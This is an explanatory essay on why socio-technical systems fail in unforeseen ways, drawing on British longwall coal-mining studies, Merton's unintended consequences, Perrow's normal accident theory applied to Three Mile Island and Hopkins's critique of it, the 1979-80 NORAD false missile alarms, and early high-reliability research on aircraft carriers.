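# Complex socio-technical systems and unintended consequences: why technology interacting with people resists prediction

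## The argument and its basic terms

A socio-technical system is a set of machines, people, organisations and rules that together produce an outcome none of them produces alone. Examples include hospital wards, stock exchanges, airlines and nuclear power stations. Since the mid-twentieth century, sociologists, safety engineers and, later, complexity scientists have argued that such systems go wrong in ways their designers did not foresee. The trouble often lies in how the parts affect one another, so the whole can fail even when every machine works to its specification and every worker does the job as written. Researchers first developed the argument by studying mines, factories and reactors. It now matters for AI too, because companies are deploying AI models among millions of people and a great deal of other software.

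### Coal, machines and work groups

The term "socio-technical" came out of research on British coal mining. In 1949 the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations, a social-research body in London, began studying work in the newly nationalised pits. Two of its members, the social scientist Eric Trist and the former miner Ken Bamforth, published the first well-known paper, *Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting*, in 1951.

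Under the older "hand-got" method, small teams dug short faces (exposed walls of coal), and each team did every task itself. Conveyor belts made it possible to work one long continuous face instead, with machines to undercut the coal and three shifts of men to do the rest. Britain was still recovering from the war, and the mechanised longwall looked like a way to restore coal production. According to *Sociotechnical Systems*, a Talking About Organizations podcast episode on the paper, Trist and Bamforth found that the new method was more efficient but scattered the men along the face and across shifts, so that no team could see the whole task any more. They also found that morale fell, the men fought and blamed each other, and the pits needed extra layers of managers because nobody could watch the entire operation.

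Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, recalled that across the industry productivity failed to rise in step with mechanisation, men were leaving for the factories, and absence among those who stayed averaged 20%. These industry-wide figures can't show that the organisation of work was to blame, since the factories may have offered better jobs. Trist, Higgin and colleagues later suggested one mechanism: machines had taken over much more of the preparation of the face than of the getting of the coal, and this unevenness strained relations among the men, which reduced output.

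A better test holds the machinery constant. In *Alternative Work Organizations*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues compared two longwalls in the same seam at neighbouring pits, with the same cutting technology and similar haulage. The "conventional" longwall split its men into 14 groups, each with one main task and its own pay. The men on the "composite" longwall formed a single team, shared one pay packet equally and rotated among tasks and shifts as they saw fit.

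| | Conventional longwall | Composite longwall |
|---|---|---|
| Men in the team | 38 | 41 |
| Separately paid groups | 14 | 1 |
| Face time spent on extra work and stoppages | 32% | under 1% |
| Shifts missed through absence | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Weeks run without losing a cut of coal | 12 | 65 |
| Output as a share of estimated potential | 78% | 95% |

On the conventional face, extra work took up 32% of the time at the face. Only 7 percentage points came from unavoidable causes, and the other 25 went on jobs that one group had made for another. The cuttermen were paid by the yard, so they did not much care if they left some coal for the next shift to dig out. The fillers, who shovelled coal onto the belt for pay by the ton, set their roof supports without much thought for the pullers, who had to take them out again. The pullers in turn left old supports in the path of the cutting machine.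 Management paid for these extra jobs too, so nobody had much reason to object.

Trist and colleagues compared only one coal face of each kind, and they admitted that the better conventional faces surely outperformed the worse composite ones. They claimed to have found only the direction of the effect, not its size. The output figures also depend on their own estimate of what each face could yield, including an allowance for poorer haulage on the conventional face. Without that allowance, the conventional face's 78% drops to 67%. The composite team had also chosen its own members, which may explain some of the difference. A comparison of two composite teams on adjacent panels in the same pit gives the theory a little more support. The team that rotated more freely always extracted 2 to 3 percentage points more of the available coal, and its absence rate held steady when the work got heavier,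 while the other team's rose.

New machinery did not always destroy good teams, though the 1951 paper, read alone, can suggest that it did. The paper left out the Haighmoor, a new seam at Bamforth's old colliery. When he went back there, he found miners who had organised themselves into largely self-run groups with the newer equipment, and who had few accidents and high output. According to Trist, the regional board of the nationalised industry stopped the research because it feared losing control over the men. It also objected to any mention of the Haighmoor in the paper, on the ground that such groups could never work on longwalls. The Durham teams later showed that they could. According to Allsop and Wray's *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working in the British Coal Mining Industry*, the miners' group autonomy outlived several new technologies and pay systems, and ended only with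 full automation and the surveillance that came with it.

The work could be organised around the machinery in more than one way, and the results depended on how well the organisation and the machinery fitted together. Trist introduced the term "socio-technical system" for this reason. Researchers had been studying firms as social systems, and engineers had been designing them as technical ones. He proposed treating people and equipment as one system that produces both output and job satisfaction.

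### Why people get effects they did not aim at

Nobody on the conventional longwall wanted a third of the working time to go to waste. It was an unintended consequence: an effect of a deliberate action that the people who took it did not aim at, whether or not they could have foreseen it. The American sociologist Robert K. Merton had already listed the causes of such effects in 1936, in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*. (His word, "unanticipated", is narrower. A doctor who prescribes a drug with a known side effect does not intend the side effect but does anticipate it.) Merton also warned against assuming that unforeseen effects are bad ones. He gave five causes:

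1. Ignorance. People act on less than they would need to know, sometimes because finding out costs more than it seems to be worth. The managers of the conventional longwall did not realise how much work their task groups were making for one another, and the undermanager put his high costs down to the men's bargaining.
2. Error. Often this is habit, the assumption that what worked before will work again. For decades managers had met each increase in scale and machinery with more bureaucracy, and they did the same at the coal face.
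3. What Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest": someone wants the near result so much that they don't look at the later ones. The cuttermen and their yards are a fair example.
4. Basic values. People do what their principles require and do not weigh the effects. Merton took his case from Max Weber: Protestants whose faith told them to work hard and live plainly grew rich by it, and the riches wore away the faith.
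5. Self-defeating prediction. A public forecast changes the situation it describes. Marx predicted that wealth would concentrate and workers would sink into misery; socialists spread the message, workers organised, and the unions slowed the very thing he had predicted.

A self-defeating prediction fails because people respond to it. Drivers who hear a forecast of a traffic jam, for example, will take another road, which can prevent the jam. This does not happen in ordinary structural engineering, because a forecast about a beam does not change how the beam bends. Any system that includes people has this problem to some degree, however well its designers understand the hardware.

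### Complex and complicated

The usual definition of a complex system comes from Herbert Simon, an American economist and computer scientist, who described it in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) as one "made up of a large number of parts that interact in a nonsimple way". He concluded that even someone who knows the parts and the laws of their interaction will find it hard in practice to infer how the whole behaves. A mechanical watch, by contrast, is complicated but not complex, because a watchmaker can predict what it will do by working out how each of its many parts affects the next.

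Four more terms describe what happens inside such systems.

Emergence occurs when a whole has a property that none of its parts has by itself. For example, lateness was not part of any single job on the conventional longwall, but 69% of the cycles were behind schedule by the end of the filling shift.

A feedback loop is a chain of effects that strengthens or weakens the change that started it. When the conventional face lagged, managers pulled maintenance men off the haulage system to help out. The haulage then got worse, and the face lagged more. The composite team had the opposite kind of loop, because when it fell behind, it worked faster until it caught up.

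Interactive complexity is the degree to which a system's parts can affect one another in unplanned ways that operators cannot see or quickly understand. For example, two safety devices may look independent on a drawing but share a power supply. If that supply fails, both devices stop working, and an operator may look for two faults when there is only one.

Tight coupling is a lack of slack in time, stock or alternatives, so that a disturbance in one part reaches others before anyone can step in. The coal face was fairly loose in this respect, since a supervisor could send extra men to a lagging shift. (The sociologist Charles Perrow introduced this pair of terms, interactive complexity and tight coupling, in the theory of accidents that he built after the Three Mile Island reactor accident of 1979.)

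A system with 100 parts has too many combinations to test them all beforehand. It has 100 × 99 ÷ 2 = 4,950 pairs and 100 × 99 × 98 ÷ 6 = 161,700 triples. At one test a minute, day and night, the pairs would take about three and a half days and the triples sixteen weeks. The 3,921,225 groups of four would take nearly seven and a half years. If each part can either work or fail, the system has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, roughly 1.27 × 10³⁰, and a computer that checked a billion of them every second would need some 40 trillion years. These counts do not include the order in which parts fail, which can matter a lot.

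This calculation overstates the problem, though, because a single test of the whole system exercises many pairs at once. For 100 two-position switches, ten well-chosen tests cover all four combinations of settings for every pair. Most pairs in a real system also interact only weakly. Simon thought that complex systems are usually "nearly decomposable" into blocks, with strong interactions within each block and weak ones between blocks, so for many purposes an engineer can study one block at a time. A good tester with a full list of parts and settings can therefore catch the faults that depend on only two or three of them.

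When a system includes people, there is no full list of settings to test. Nobody planning a longwall mine would have listed "pullers leave old supports in the cutting track". The men began doing this on their own, under a pay system designed for other reasons.

### The argument in steps

The general argument about unforeseen failures in socio-technical systems runs like this:

1. What a socio-technical system does depends on how its machines, people, organisations and rules affect one another, as well as on how each of them works by itself.
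2. The number of possible combinations grows so much faster than the number of parts that designers can examine only a small share of them in advance.
3. People and organisations change what they do in response to the technology, and to forecasts about it, so that new interactions appear after the designers have finished.
4. Some of the interactions that nobody has examined are harmful.
5. Where interactive complexity is high, operators cannot quickly understand a harmful interaction once it has begun; where coupling is tight, they have no time to stop it.
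6. Therefore, in systems with both properties, some deliberate actions will have serious consequences that the people who took them did not foresee. Better parts and more testing will make these rarer but will not remove them.

Premise 2 is the weakest support for the argument, because the untested combinations may hardly matter if the system really does divide into separate blocks. Premise 3 matters more to the argument, and evidence from the coal faces supports it, at least for the way men respond to pay. Premise 5 is a condition that many systems do not meet. The longwall did not meet it, so its troubles appeared as lost tonnage and missed shifts over many months rather than as one sudden disaster.

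The conclusion also leaves out how often such failures happen, so someone could accept it and still judge a particular reactor or piece of software safe enough to run. Arguing about whether it is safe enough would require a failure rate, which the premises don't include.

### Three meanings of "unpredictable"

After an accident, people tend to call it unpredictable, and they may mean any of three quite different things.

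- *Uncomputable*: nobody could have worked out the outcome beforehand, even with good knowledge of the parts. The weather on a given day two months from now is like this, because small errors in today's measurements grow until the forecast is worthless.
- *Unimagined*: someone could have worked it out, but nobody thought to ask. The planners of the longwall seem to belong here. By Trist's account engineers designed whatever organisation the technology seemed to require and did not consider the cost to people. An afternoon with the pay rules would have been enough to show that a man on piece rates by the yard has little reason to tidy up after himself.
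- *Unheeded*: somebody knew, and the knowledge did not change what was done. In 1958 the Tavistock researchers gave the National Coal Board a report on the Durham pits, where composite working had yielded 25% more coal than a matched face and halved accidents, sickness and absence. The Board did not dispute the results. It was busy closing uneconomic pits and keeping the union on its side, and it left the matter there.

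The same waste of working time went from unimagined to unheeded within about a decade, although the coal and the machines had not changed. The distinction matters because the two kinds of failure need different remedies. More imagination doesn't help when people have already predicted the failure in writing, and a better channel for warnings is useful only if someone has foreseen the problem.

Hindsight makes failures harder to sort. After a disaster, investigators will usually find a memo warning of it, but they are much less likely to look for memos warning of disasters that never happened. A failure counts as unheeded only if the warning stood out from the others *at the time* to someone who could have acted on it. Different labels can also apply to different features of one event. Nobody could have predicted which day the conventional longwall would lose a cut, but a supervisor who had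 watched it lag for ten weeks could have predicted that it would lose one.

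## The Three Mile Island reactor accident, 1979

Operators of a nuclear reactor have much less slack than supervisors at a coal face had. At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, a power station near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, lost its normal cooling. Within about fifteen seconds, several faults had combined to cause a leak, which nobody in the control room recognised for more than two hours. By then the core was overheating badly, and about half of it melted. It was the most serious accident in US commercial nuclear power history, although the small releases of radioactivity had no detectable effect on anyone's health, according to the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. Charles Perrow wrote a paper on the accident for the presidential commission that investigated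 it, and made it the main example in his theory of "normal accidents".

### How the reactor lost its water

The reactor had two separate circuits of water. In the first, pumps pushed water through the core, where the uranium fuel heated it, and high pressure kept most of it from boiling. This water then passed through the steam generators, where it heated the second circuit's water through the walls of thin tubes. That water boiled, and its steam drove the turbine that made electricity.

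The pressuriser, a tank connected to the first circuit, normally held water in its lower half and steam in its upper half. Steam, unlike water, compresses easily, so it cushioned the pipes against shocks. A relief valve at the top of the tank let steam out if the pressure rose too far.

1. The evening before, workers had tried to clear a blocked water filter with compressed air. A little water, perhaps a cupful, got into an air line that served the plant's instruments. This probably caused the pumps that fed the steam generators to stop, and the turbine shut down.
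2. Emergency pumps started, as they should have, but the valves in their pipes were shut. Workers had probably left them shut after a test two days earlier. A repair tag hid one of the two lights that would have alerted the operators, who took eight minutes to find the problem.
3. Less heat was now leaving the first circuit, so its pressure rose and the relief valve opened. Eight seconds after the turbine stopped, control rods dropped into the core and ended the chain reaction. The radioactive material in the fuel still gave off heat, at first about 6% of the reactor's earlier power.
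4. The pressure fell again and the control system cut the power to the relief valve, which should have closed it. The valve stuck open. On the control panel its lamp went out, and the operators concluded that it had closed. The lamp showed only whether the valve was receiving the signal to open.
5. The first circuit was now losing water through the top of the pressuriser. As steam escaped there, water from the rest of the circuit surged up into the tank. The falling pressure also let water boil around the fuel, and the steam bubbles pushed still more water into the pressuriser. The tank filled up while the circuit as a whole was emptying.
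6. An emergency system, high-pressure injection, came on to pump cold water into the circuit. The operators saw the pressuriser filling and cut the flow back. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, the science advocacy group gives the resulting balance: 700 gallons a minute were leaving through the stuck valve and more than 100 through another line, and only 50 were coming in.
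7. After about 80 minutes the main pumps were moving a mixture of steam and water, which can wreck a pump, and the operators soon turned them off. They expected the water to keep circulating by itself, but steam blocked its path. Soon after six o'clock the top of the core was dry. The metal tubes around the fuel reacted with the steam, which produced hydrogen and more heat.
8. A man who had just arrived for the next shift noticed that the pipe below the relief valve was too hot. He closed a second valve behind it, and the leak stopped. The circuit had lost about 32,000 gallons, a third of its water.

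That afternoon the hydrogen exploded in the containment building, the thick concrete shell around the reactor, and the pressure reached about half of what the designers had allowed for. Outside help had been slow to arrive. According to former NRC commissioner John Ahearne, in the National Academies' *Three Mile Island and Bhopal*, the utility took 2 hours and 50 minutes to declare an emergency. When it phoned the NRC's office at 7:10, the switchboard had not yet opened for the day.

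### Why the operators cut back the emergency cooling

If the operators had left the emergency pumps alone, the core would probably have stayed under water. But no gauge measured the water level in the reactor, so they judged it from the pressuriser, assuming that if this tank was nearly full, the reactor was full too. That inference was sound in normal operation. They had also been trained never to let the pressuriser fill completely, or "go solid", because without the cushion of steam a shock could break the pipes. In the leaks they had trained for, the pressure and the pressuriser level fell together, but here the level rose as the pressure fell, and no procedure covered that.

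The operators could explain away most of the evidence of a leak. The pipe below the relief valve was hot, but the valve had been leaking slightly for weeks. An operator attributed a sudden pressure spike to a faulty instrument, which was reasonable because other instruments were faulty. So many alarms were sounding that the operators had to turn some off. The computer's printer jammed and at one point was an hour and a half behind. One supervisor later testified that "each time we made a decision it was based on something we knew about".

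*Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (Perrow, 1981) reported that engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, the company that built the reactor, had also feared a full pressuriser when they discussed whether to tell operators to keep the pumps running. The company gave that instruction after the accident. Some months later, operators at another plant followed it and it proved dangerous, so the company went back to something closer to the old rule. Whether to cut the flow depended on the kind of accident, which operators could not yet know when they had to decide.

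Still, the leak could be diagnosed. Within 15 minutes, the tank that caught the escaping water had overfilled and an alarm had sounded for water in the containment building's drainage pit. An overfull but sealed circuit would have caused neither. The newcomer who arrived at six o'clock worked out the problem quickly, perhaps because he had not spent two hours acting on a different explanation.

Investigators disagreed about how much to blame the operators. The president's commission criticised everyone but named the operators' "inappropriate actions" as the major cause. The Essex Corporation, consultants to the NRC, instead blamed the design of the equipment, the way it presented information, and the procedures and training. Ahearne blamed awkward machinery, poorly trained or incompetent operators, and a regulatory process that had lulled managers into neglecting their own responsibilities.

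### Perrow's theory

Perrow thought that better operators and better equipment would help with ordinary accidents but could not have prevented this kind. He called it a normal accident (in later work also a "system accident") and gave it four characteristics:

1. There are warning signs, but people can recognise them as warnings only in retrospect.
2. Several pieces of equipment or design fail, as some always will.
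3. Operators make errors, most of which nobody would call errors until the logic of the accident becomes clear.
4. The faults interact, and together they do far more damage than the sum of what each would do alone.

Perrow contrasted this with a "discrete accident", in which one thing fails, the backup works and engineers fix the fault. Babcock & Wilcox argued that Three Mile Island was a discrete accident because a valve had failed, the plant had planned means of dealing with it, and the operators had not used them. Perrow answered that owners like this label because it lets them keep the system. Operator training was also biased toward discrete accidents. It covered accidents the designers had anticipated, generally with one major cause, because the number of possible accidents with several causes is nearly limitless.

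By "normal", Perrow meant that such accidents follow from the structure of the system, not that they are frequent. As he put it in *Normal Accidents* (1984), "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." In the 1981 article he had used "highly interactive" and "tightly coupled" interchangeably, but in the book he separated interactive complexity from tight coupling and used them as the two axes of a chart. The opposite of complex interaction is linear interaction, in which a fault spreads in an order that people expect and can usually see.

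| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dam: central control suits it | Nuclear plant: needs central and local control at once |
| Loose coupling | Post office: either kind of control works | University: local control suits it |

If a dam fails, the water reaches the valley before anyone can do much, but engineers understand the sequence and can prepare for it. A post office can hold the mail when a van is late. In a university, a change to one course may have unexpected effects on admissions or research, but people have months to notice and adjust. Perrow put mining in the same cell as universities, which fits what happened on the longwall.

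Only the nuclear plant's cell combines the two dangerous properties, and Perrow thought that no organisation could properly run a system of this kind. When faults combine in ways that nobody planned for, the people closest to them need the freedom to investigate and improvise, which calls for decentralised control. When a disturbance spreads within minutes, an improvised action in one place can upset everything else, so everyone has to follow orders settled in advance, which calls for centralised control. At Three Mile Island the operators did follow a standing rule, to keep the pressuriser from filling, and it was the wrong rule for that leak. If they had been free to ignore such rules, they might have broken the pipes on another day. (A group of researchers later replied that some organisations manage to switch between the two kinds of control, a claim that false alarms in the US nuclear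 warning system put to the test.)

Designers can loosen the coupling to some extent. Perrow noted that the steam generators in Babcock & Wilcox's design could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 or 30 in other firms' designs. The design was commercially attractive because the reactor could keep running when the turbine stopped. After the accident, the company had the reactor shut down whenever the turbine did. Such changes have a limit, because any large reactor's fuel must be cooled for days after the chain reaction ends. Extra safety devices can also add complexity. The plant had a backup system for returning leaked water to the reactor, but staff considered it too leaky to trust, and a supervisor vented radioactive gas instead.

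### Giving up some technologies

In the book, Perrow sorted technologies into three groups by weighing their potential for catastrophe against how hard it would be to do without them. He concluded that society should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons, restrict marine transport and some genetic research, and keep but improve others, such as chemical plants and air travel. Chemical plants and aircraft are also in the dangerous cell of the chart, but he thought people could not easily do without them.

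Perrow's case against nuclear power therefore depended on there being alternatives. In 1981 he wrote that reactors supplied about 12% of US electricity, while non-nuclear plants kept for peak demand had more than twice that capacity standing idle. He also thought energy saving and solar power had shown more potential than experts expected.

The comparison left out the large harm that fossil fuels do in normal use. Perrow called a system "high-risk" if an accident in it could kill hundreds of people at once or harm many more. This definition excludes the smoke and greenhouse gases from burning fossil fuel, because power stations emit them by design. A coal plant can therefore look like a low-risk alternative even if its ordinary operation kills more people than a reactor's rare accidents do. To decide between them, one would need the failure rate and the harm that each source does per unit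 of electricity, and Perrow's theory provides neither.

### The warnings before the accident

Much the same accident had begun on 24 September 1977 at Davis-Besse, a plant near Toledo, Ohio, with a reactor from the same manufacturer. The relief valve stuck open, the pressuriser level rose while the pressure in the core fell, and the operators cut back the emergency injection. But the reactor was running at only about 9% of capacity, and the operators found the stuck valve before it could damage the core.

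A Babcock & Wilcox engineer named Kelley investigated an accident that happened eighteen months before Three Mile Island. He then wrote a memo proposing that the company warn every plant with this equipment against cutting the injection too early. His superior, Dunn, sent a further memo round the company. One engineer responded, but he had misunderstood it. Dunn's memo then went to the customer-service division, where a manager named Karrasch said he had passed it to two subordinates, who did not remember seeing it. Another manager, Novack, kept calling for an answer. Eventually someone asked Karrasch about it at the water cooler, and he replied with something like "it's okay, no problem". The man was unsure which problem Karrasch meant, but did not ask. Perrow put the delay at nineteen months, which must be slightly too long, because the two accidents were only eighteen months apart. After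 Three Mile Island the company sent the warning out quickly.

Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, had reached the same conclusion by analysis. The authority, a federal power company, was considering buying a similar reactor. Michelson described how a small leak could raise the pressuriser level, lead operators to cut back the injection and leave the core uncovered. The NRC received his report in November 1977 and did not share it. Babcock & Wilcox received it in April 1978 and replied nine months later, two months before the accident, that it had already considered these matters.

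Perrow did not think these documents showed that the accident was foreseeable. Utilities were sending the NRC some 2,000 reports of safety-related events every year, and the agency had no reasonable way to analyse them. The same type of relief valve had failed at least 11 times at other plants. Most such events lead to nothing serious, and an organisation that stopped for each of them would never run. Perrow thought only hindsight made these few documents stand out. Members of the president's commission saw a failure of communication in the Karrasch story, but Perrow compared that diagnosis to phlogiston, the imaginary substance that early chemists used to explain fire. Karrasch said he had given the memo a low priority, behind work that new NRC safety standards required of his office, and Perrow thought he was right.

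This answer works well for the 2,000 annual reports but much less well for the memo. Kelley and Dunn worked for the manufacturer, drew on a real incident, described the specific mistake and asked for a specific, inexpensive response, and their colleague pursued the matter for months. Their warning stood out at the time to people who could have acted on it. Perrow also called Michelson's description of the accident "remarkably prescient", which is hard to reconcile with Perrow's claim in the same article that a normal accident is unforeseeable. The company's best defence is that its engineers disagreed about the advice, and the later trouble with the new instruction suggests that they had some reason to. But someone needed to settle that disagreement, and nobody did.

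### Hopkins's criticism

The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued in *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999) that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents, that its concepts are too vague to show which ones, and that it seems to be wrong in some crucial respects. He also argued that the theory was of very little use for policy, and that attempts to extend it with ideas about organisations, interest groups and power had in effect replaced it with a different theory.

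Three Mile Island itself supports the complaint about vagueness, because the plant was tightly coupled by one measure and had a fair amount of slack by another. Its steam generators could boil dry in minutes. But about two hours passed between the relief valve sticking open and the core becoming uncovered, and at any point in that time one person could have stopped the leak by closing one valve. The operators had time to act but lacked the right diagnosis. Perrow offered no scale for either of his dimensions, so two careful people could put the same plant in different cells, and neither could show that the other was wrong.

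The narrow scope matters less by itself, because a theory that covers only a few accidents is still useful if they include the worst ones and people can tell in advance which systems it covers.

Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, re-examined the theory's best example and argued that it was not a normal accident in Perrow's sense. He argued that management failures, especially in passing on information, readily explain it, as they do a wide variety of other disasters. He also observed that Perrow had wanted to shift blame away from front-line operators, and that blaming management does this equally well.

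Perrow and Hopkins disagree mainly about whether good management could have prevented the accident. If every large organisation will inevitably mislay some important warnings, then communication is another part of the system that sometimes fails, and Hopkins's evidence fits Perrow's theory. But if a better-run company would have sent the memo out in 1978, the accident was avoidable and the label "normal" is misleading. Hopkins seems to have the stronger case here. Babcock & Wilcox sent the warning promptly after the accident, which shows that it had needed no new technology or research to do so. Perrow better explains what happened in the control room, where several minor faults together produced readings that made the wrong action look right.

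### The forecast of sixteen accidents

In 1981 Perrow wrote that at least sixteen serious accidents or near accidents had preceded Three Mile Island in the United States, and he predicted "about sixteen more" in the next five years. He counted those five years as 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). US plants had run for about 500 reactor-years by the time of the accident. At the old rate, another 400 would produce about 13 events (16 ÷ 500 × 400), so he was assuming that the industry would improve little or not at all.

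He did not say what makes an event a "near accident", and the result depends almost entirely on that.

| What one counts at US commercial plants, mid-1981 to mid-1986 | Number |
|---|---|
| Accidents that melted part of a core | 0 |
| Well-known close calls | at least 5 |
| Events that the NRC's precursor studies later judged to carry at least a one-in-a-million chance of core damage | dozens |
| Safety-related events that utilities reported to the NRC | thousands |

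The close calls were serious. In January 1982 a steam generator tube burst at Ginna, in New York State. A relief valve stuck open, as one had at Three Mile Island, but this time the operators promptly closed the valve behind it. At Salem, in New Jersey, the automatic shutdown system failed twice within four days in February 1983, and operators stopped the reactor by hand both times. In June 1985 Davis-Besse lost all water supply to its steam generators for several minutes. San Onofre and Rancho Seco, both in California, had bad accidents later that year. Another judge might add or remove a few events, but would have trouble reaching sixteen without including much milder ones. The forecast was too high by the standard that most readers in 1981 probably had in mind.

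The absence of another meltdown in those five years is very weak evidence that plants had become safer. At a rate of one meltdown per 500 reactor-years, 400 reactor-years would bring 0.8 meltdowns on average, and the chance of having none would be about 45%. The longer record is more informative, because US plants have since run for something like 4,000 reactor-years without another meltdown. At the same rate, about eight would be expected, and the chance of none would be roughly one in 3,000. However, that rate comes from a single accident and from a period that ended with it, so it may have been too high from the start. If the true rate was one in 2,000, the chance of no meltdowns over the longer record was about 14% even without any improvement in safety.

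Other countries had worse accidents. The reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded in April 1986. This was within Perrow's five years, but he was writing about the American industry. In 2011 three cores melted at Fukushima in Japan after a tsunami flooded the plant's emergency generators. That was a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several safeguards at once. Perrow had written in 1981 that it was "easy to imagine" an earthquake or a storm cutting off a plant's main and backup power together.

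## False alarms in the US nuclear warning system, 1979 and 1980

Perrow put military early warning in the same cell of his chart as nuclear power because its parts interact in complex ways and its operators have only minutes to act. Three times between November 1979 and June 1980, screens at US command posts falsely showed a Soviet missile attack. Each time, officers realised the error within minutes, and no bombers took off. The incidents later became evidence in a dispute over Perrow's main claim, that no organisation can reliably prevent accidents in such a system.

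The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), run jointly by the United States and Canada, had its computers inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Satellites could detect the heat of burning rocket motors, and ground radars could then detect the missiles themselves, so a real attack should have shown up in two physically different ways. NORAD sent its analysis to three other command posts, including those of the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers. These posts also received some data directly from the satellites and from the radars used to detect submarine-launched missiles.

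A missile from the Soviet Union would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine could take less. When something looked suspicious, duty officers held a "missile display conference" by phone. If NORAD's commander thought the threat might be real, a "threat assessment conference" with more senior people followed, and after that a "missile attack conference" with the president. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), lists 3,703 routine display conferences from January 1979 to June 1980, another 147 about possible threats, and four threat assessment conferences. Nobody had ever called a missile attack conference.

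### The test data, 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979, displays at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a mass Soviet attack. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, NORAD was using the computers that ran the live warning system to test software that simulated an attack, and the simulated missiles somehow passed into the regular display. The collection calls newspaper reports that someone had loaded the wrong tape a distortion. Engineers could not reproduce the failure, and four months later NORAD's commander still did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

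NORAD alerted its interceptor force, and ten fighters took off. The aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war also took off, without him aboard. The alarm lasted about six minutes, according to press reports. It ended because the satellites and radars had detected no launches. NORAD officers later told Senator Hart that they had thought almost from the start that the warning was very probably false.

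A more dramatic version comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, a former White House aide and later Secretary of Defense. In his account, an aide, William Odom, woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning and told him that about 250 missiles were coming. Odom called again to raise the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from phoning the president when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. Gates heard this story second-hand. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* describes a different false alarm, in which the Pentagon's command post phoned Odom early in the morning about a single missile off Oregon and he told Brzezinski afterwards. Gates's story may therefore combine two events.

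Three command posts saw the same apparent attack that day, but all three got their data from NORAD's computers. Their agreement was therefore no stronger evidence than a single report, though it could easily have looked like confirmation.

NORAD's staff already knew of the hazard and had asked for a separate computer for testing, but their superiors had refused for lack of funds. After the alarm, the Air Force built a test centre away from the mountain. It cost $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO).

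### The failed chip, 3 and 6 June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at SAC showed two missiles coming from submarines, and eighteen seconds later, more. SAC's officers phoned NORAD, where nobody had seen any sign of a launch. SAC's duty controller still sent the alert crews to their aircraft to start the engines, because bombers on the ground would have only a few minutes to escape a real attack. The display cleared, and SAC told the crews to shut down their engines but stay aboard. SAC's display then showed land-based missiles, and later the Pentagon's display showed missiles from submarines.

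Within minutes of the first warning, officers at all the command posts decided the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack, and the posts were seeing different attacks.

The Pentagon's duty officer then called a threat assessment conference, mainly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But calling one also required the Pacific Command's airborne command post to prepare for take-off. It took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack, and stayed in the air for several hours.

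NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration again to find the fault. The false missile warning recurred on the afternoon of 6 June, and SAC's crews started their engines again. GAO later listed this as another threat assessment conference, but *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo from that day, records that the military kept its response below that level.

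The trouble came from the way NORAD tested its communication lines. It constantly sent the other posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. Investigators concluded that a 46-cent chip in the equipment that assembled these messages had failed and was randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s, so 000 might become 002 or 200. NORAD had no display of what it was sending out, so its officers could see nothing wrong when SAC phoned. The diagnosis was not quite certain, because, as Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter in July, NORAD couldn't get the chip to fail again in tests.

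NORAD took the missile counts out of the test message, added error checks and installed a display of its outgoing messages. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the direct feeds before sending crews to their aircraft.

GAO concluded, plausibly, that the November and June failures had both been preventable. In November, managers had failed to heed a request. In June, apparently nobody had foreseen that one wrong digit could turn a line test, which closely resembled a warning, into a false alert. But Brown told Carter to expect another false alert someday from an unrelated malfunction, and GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* reported that false events were still occurring in 1985. This record is consistent with a weaker form of Perrow's theory, in which engineers can prevent each fault once they know about it but don't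 know about all of them.

### The aircraft carriers

In the 1980s a group of researchers at Berkeley began studying organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow. They called them high-reliability organisations because the way they were organised let them run hazardous technology with very few accidents. The group studied an electricity grid, air traffic control and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes what the researchers saw on several carriers at sea. Aircraft took off and landed on a short, moving deck, among fuel and bombs. Many of the crew were about twenty years old, and nearly the whole crew changed every forty months or so. By the usual rules of management, these conditions should have led to poor results.

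The researchers credited four features:

1. *Self-design.* Manuals covered single tasks but not how to fit them together. Crews had worked that out at sea over decades, as jets replaced propeller aircraft and angled decks replaced straight ones, and much of it existed only in practice.
2. *Constant training.* Because people kept leaving, almost everyone on board was both teaching and learning. Newcomers questioned old routines and veterans defended them, which made it harder for anyone to become complacent.
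3. *Flexible authority.* The ship had a steep hierarchy on paper, but even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had a duty to stop flight operations on seeing a danger. Nobody punished a sailor who turned out to be wrong.
4. *Redundancy*, or backup. Several people checked the same thing. At least three, for example, controlled the setting of the cables that stop a landing aircraft.

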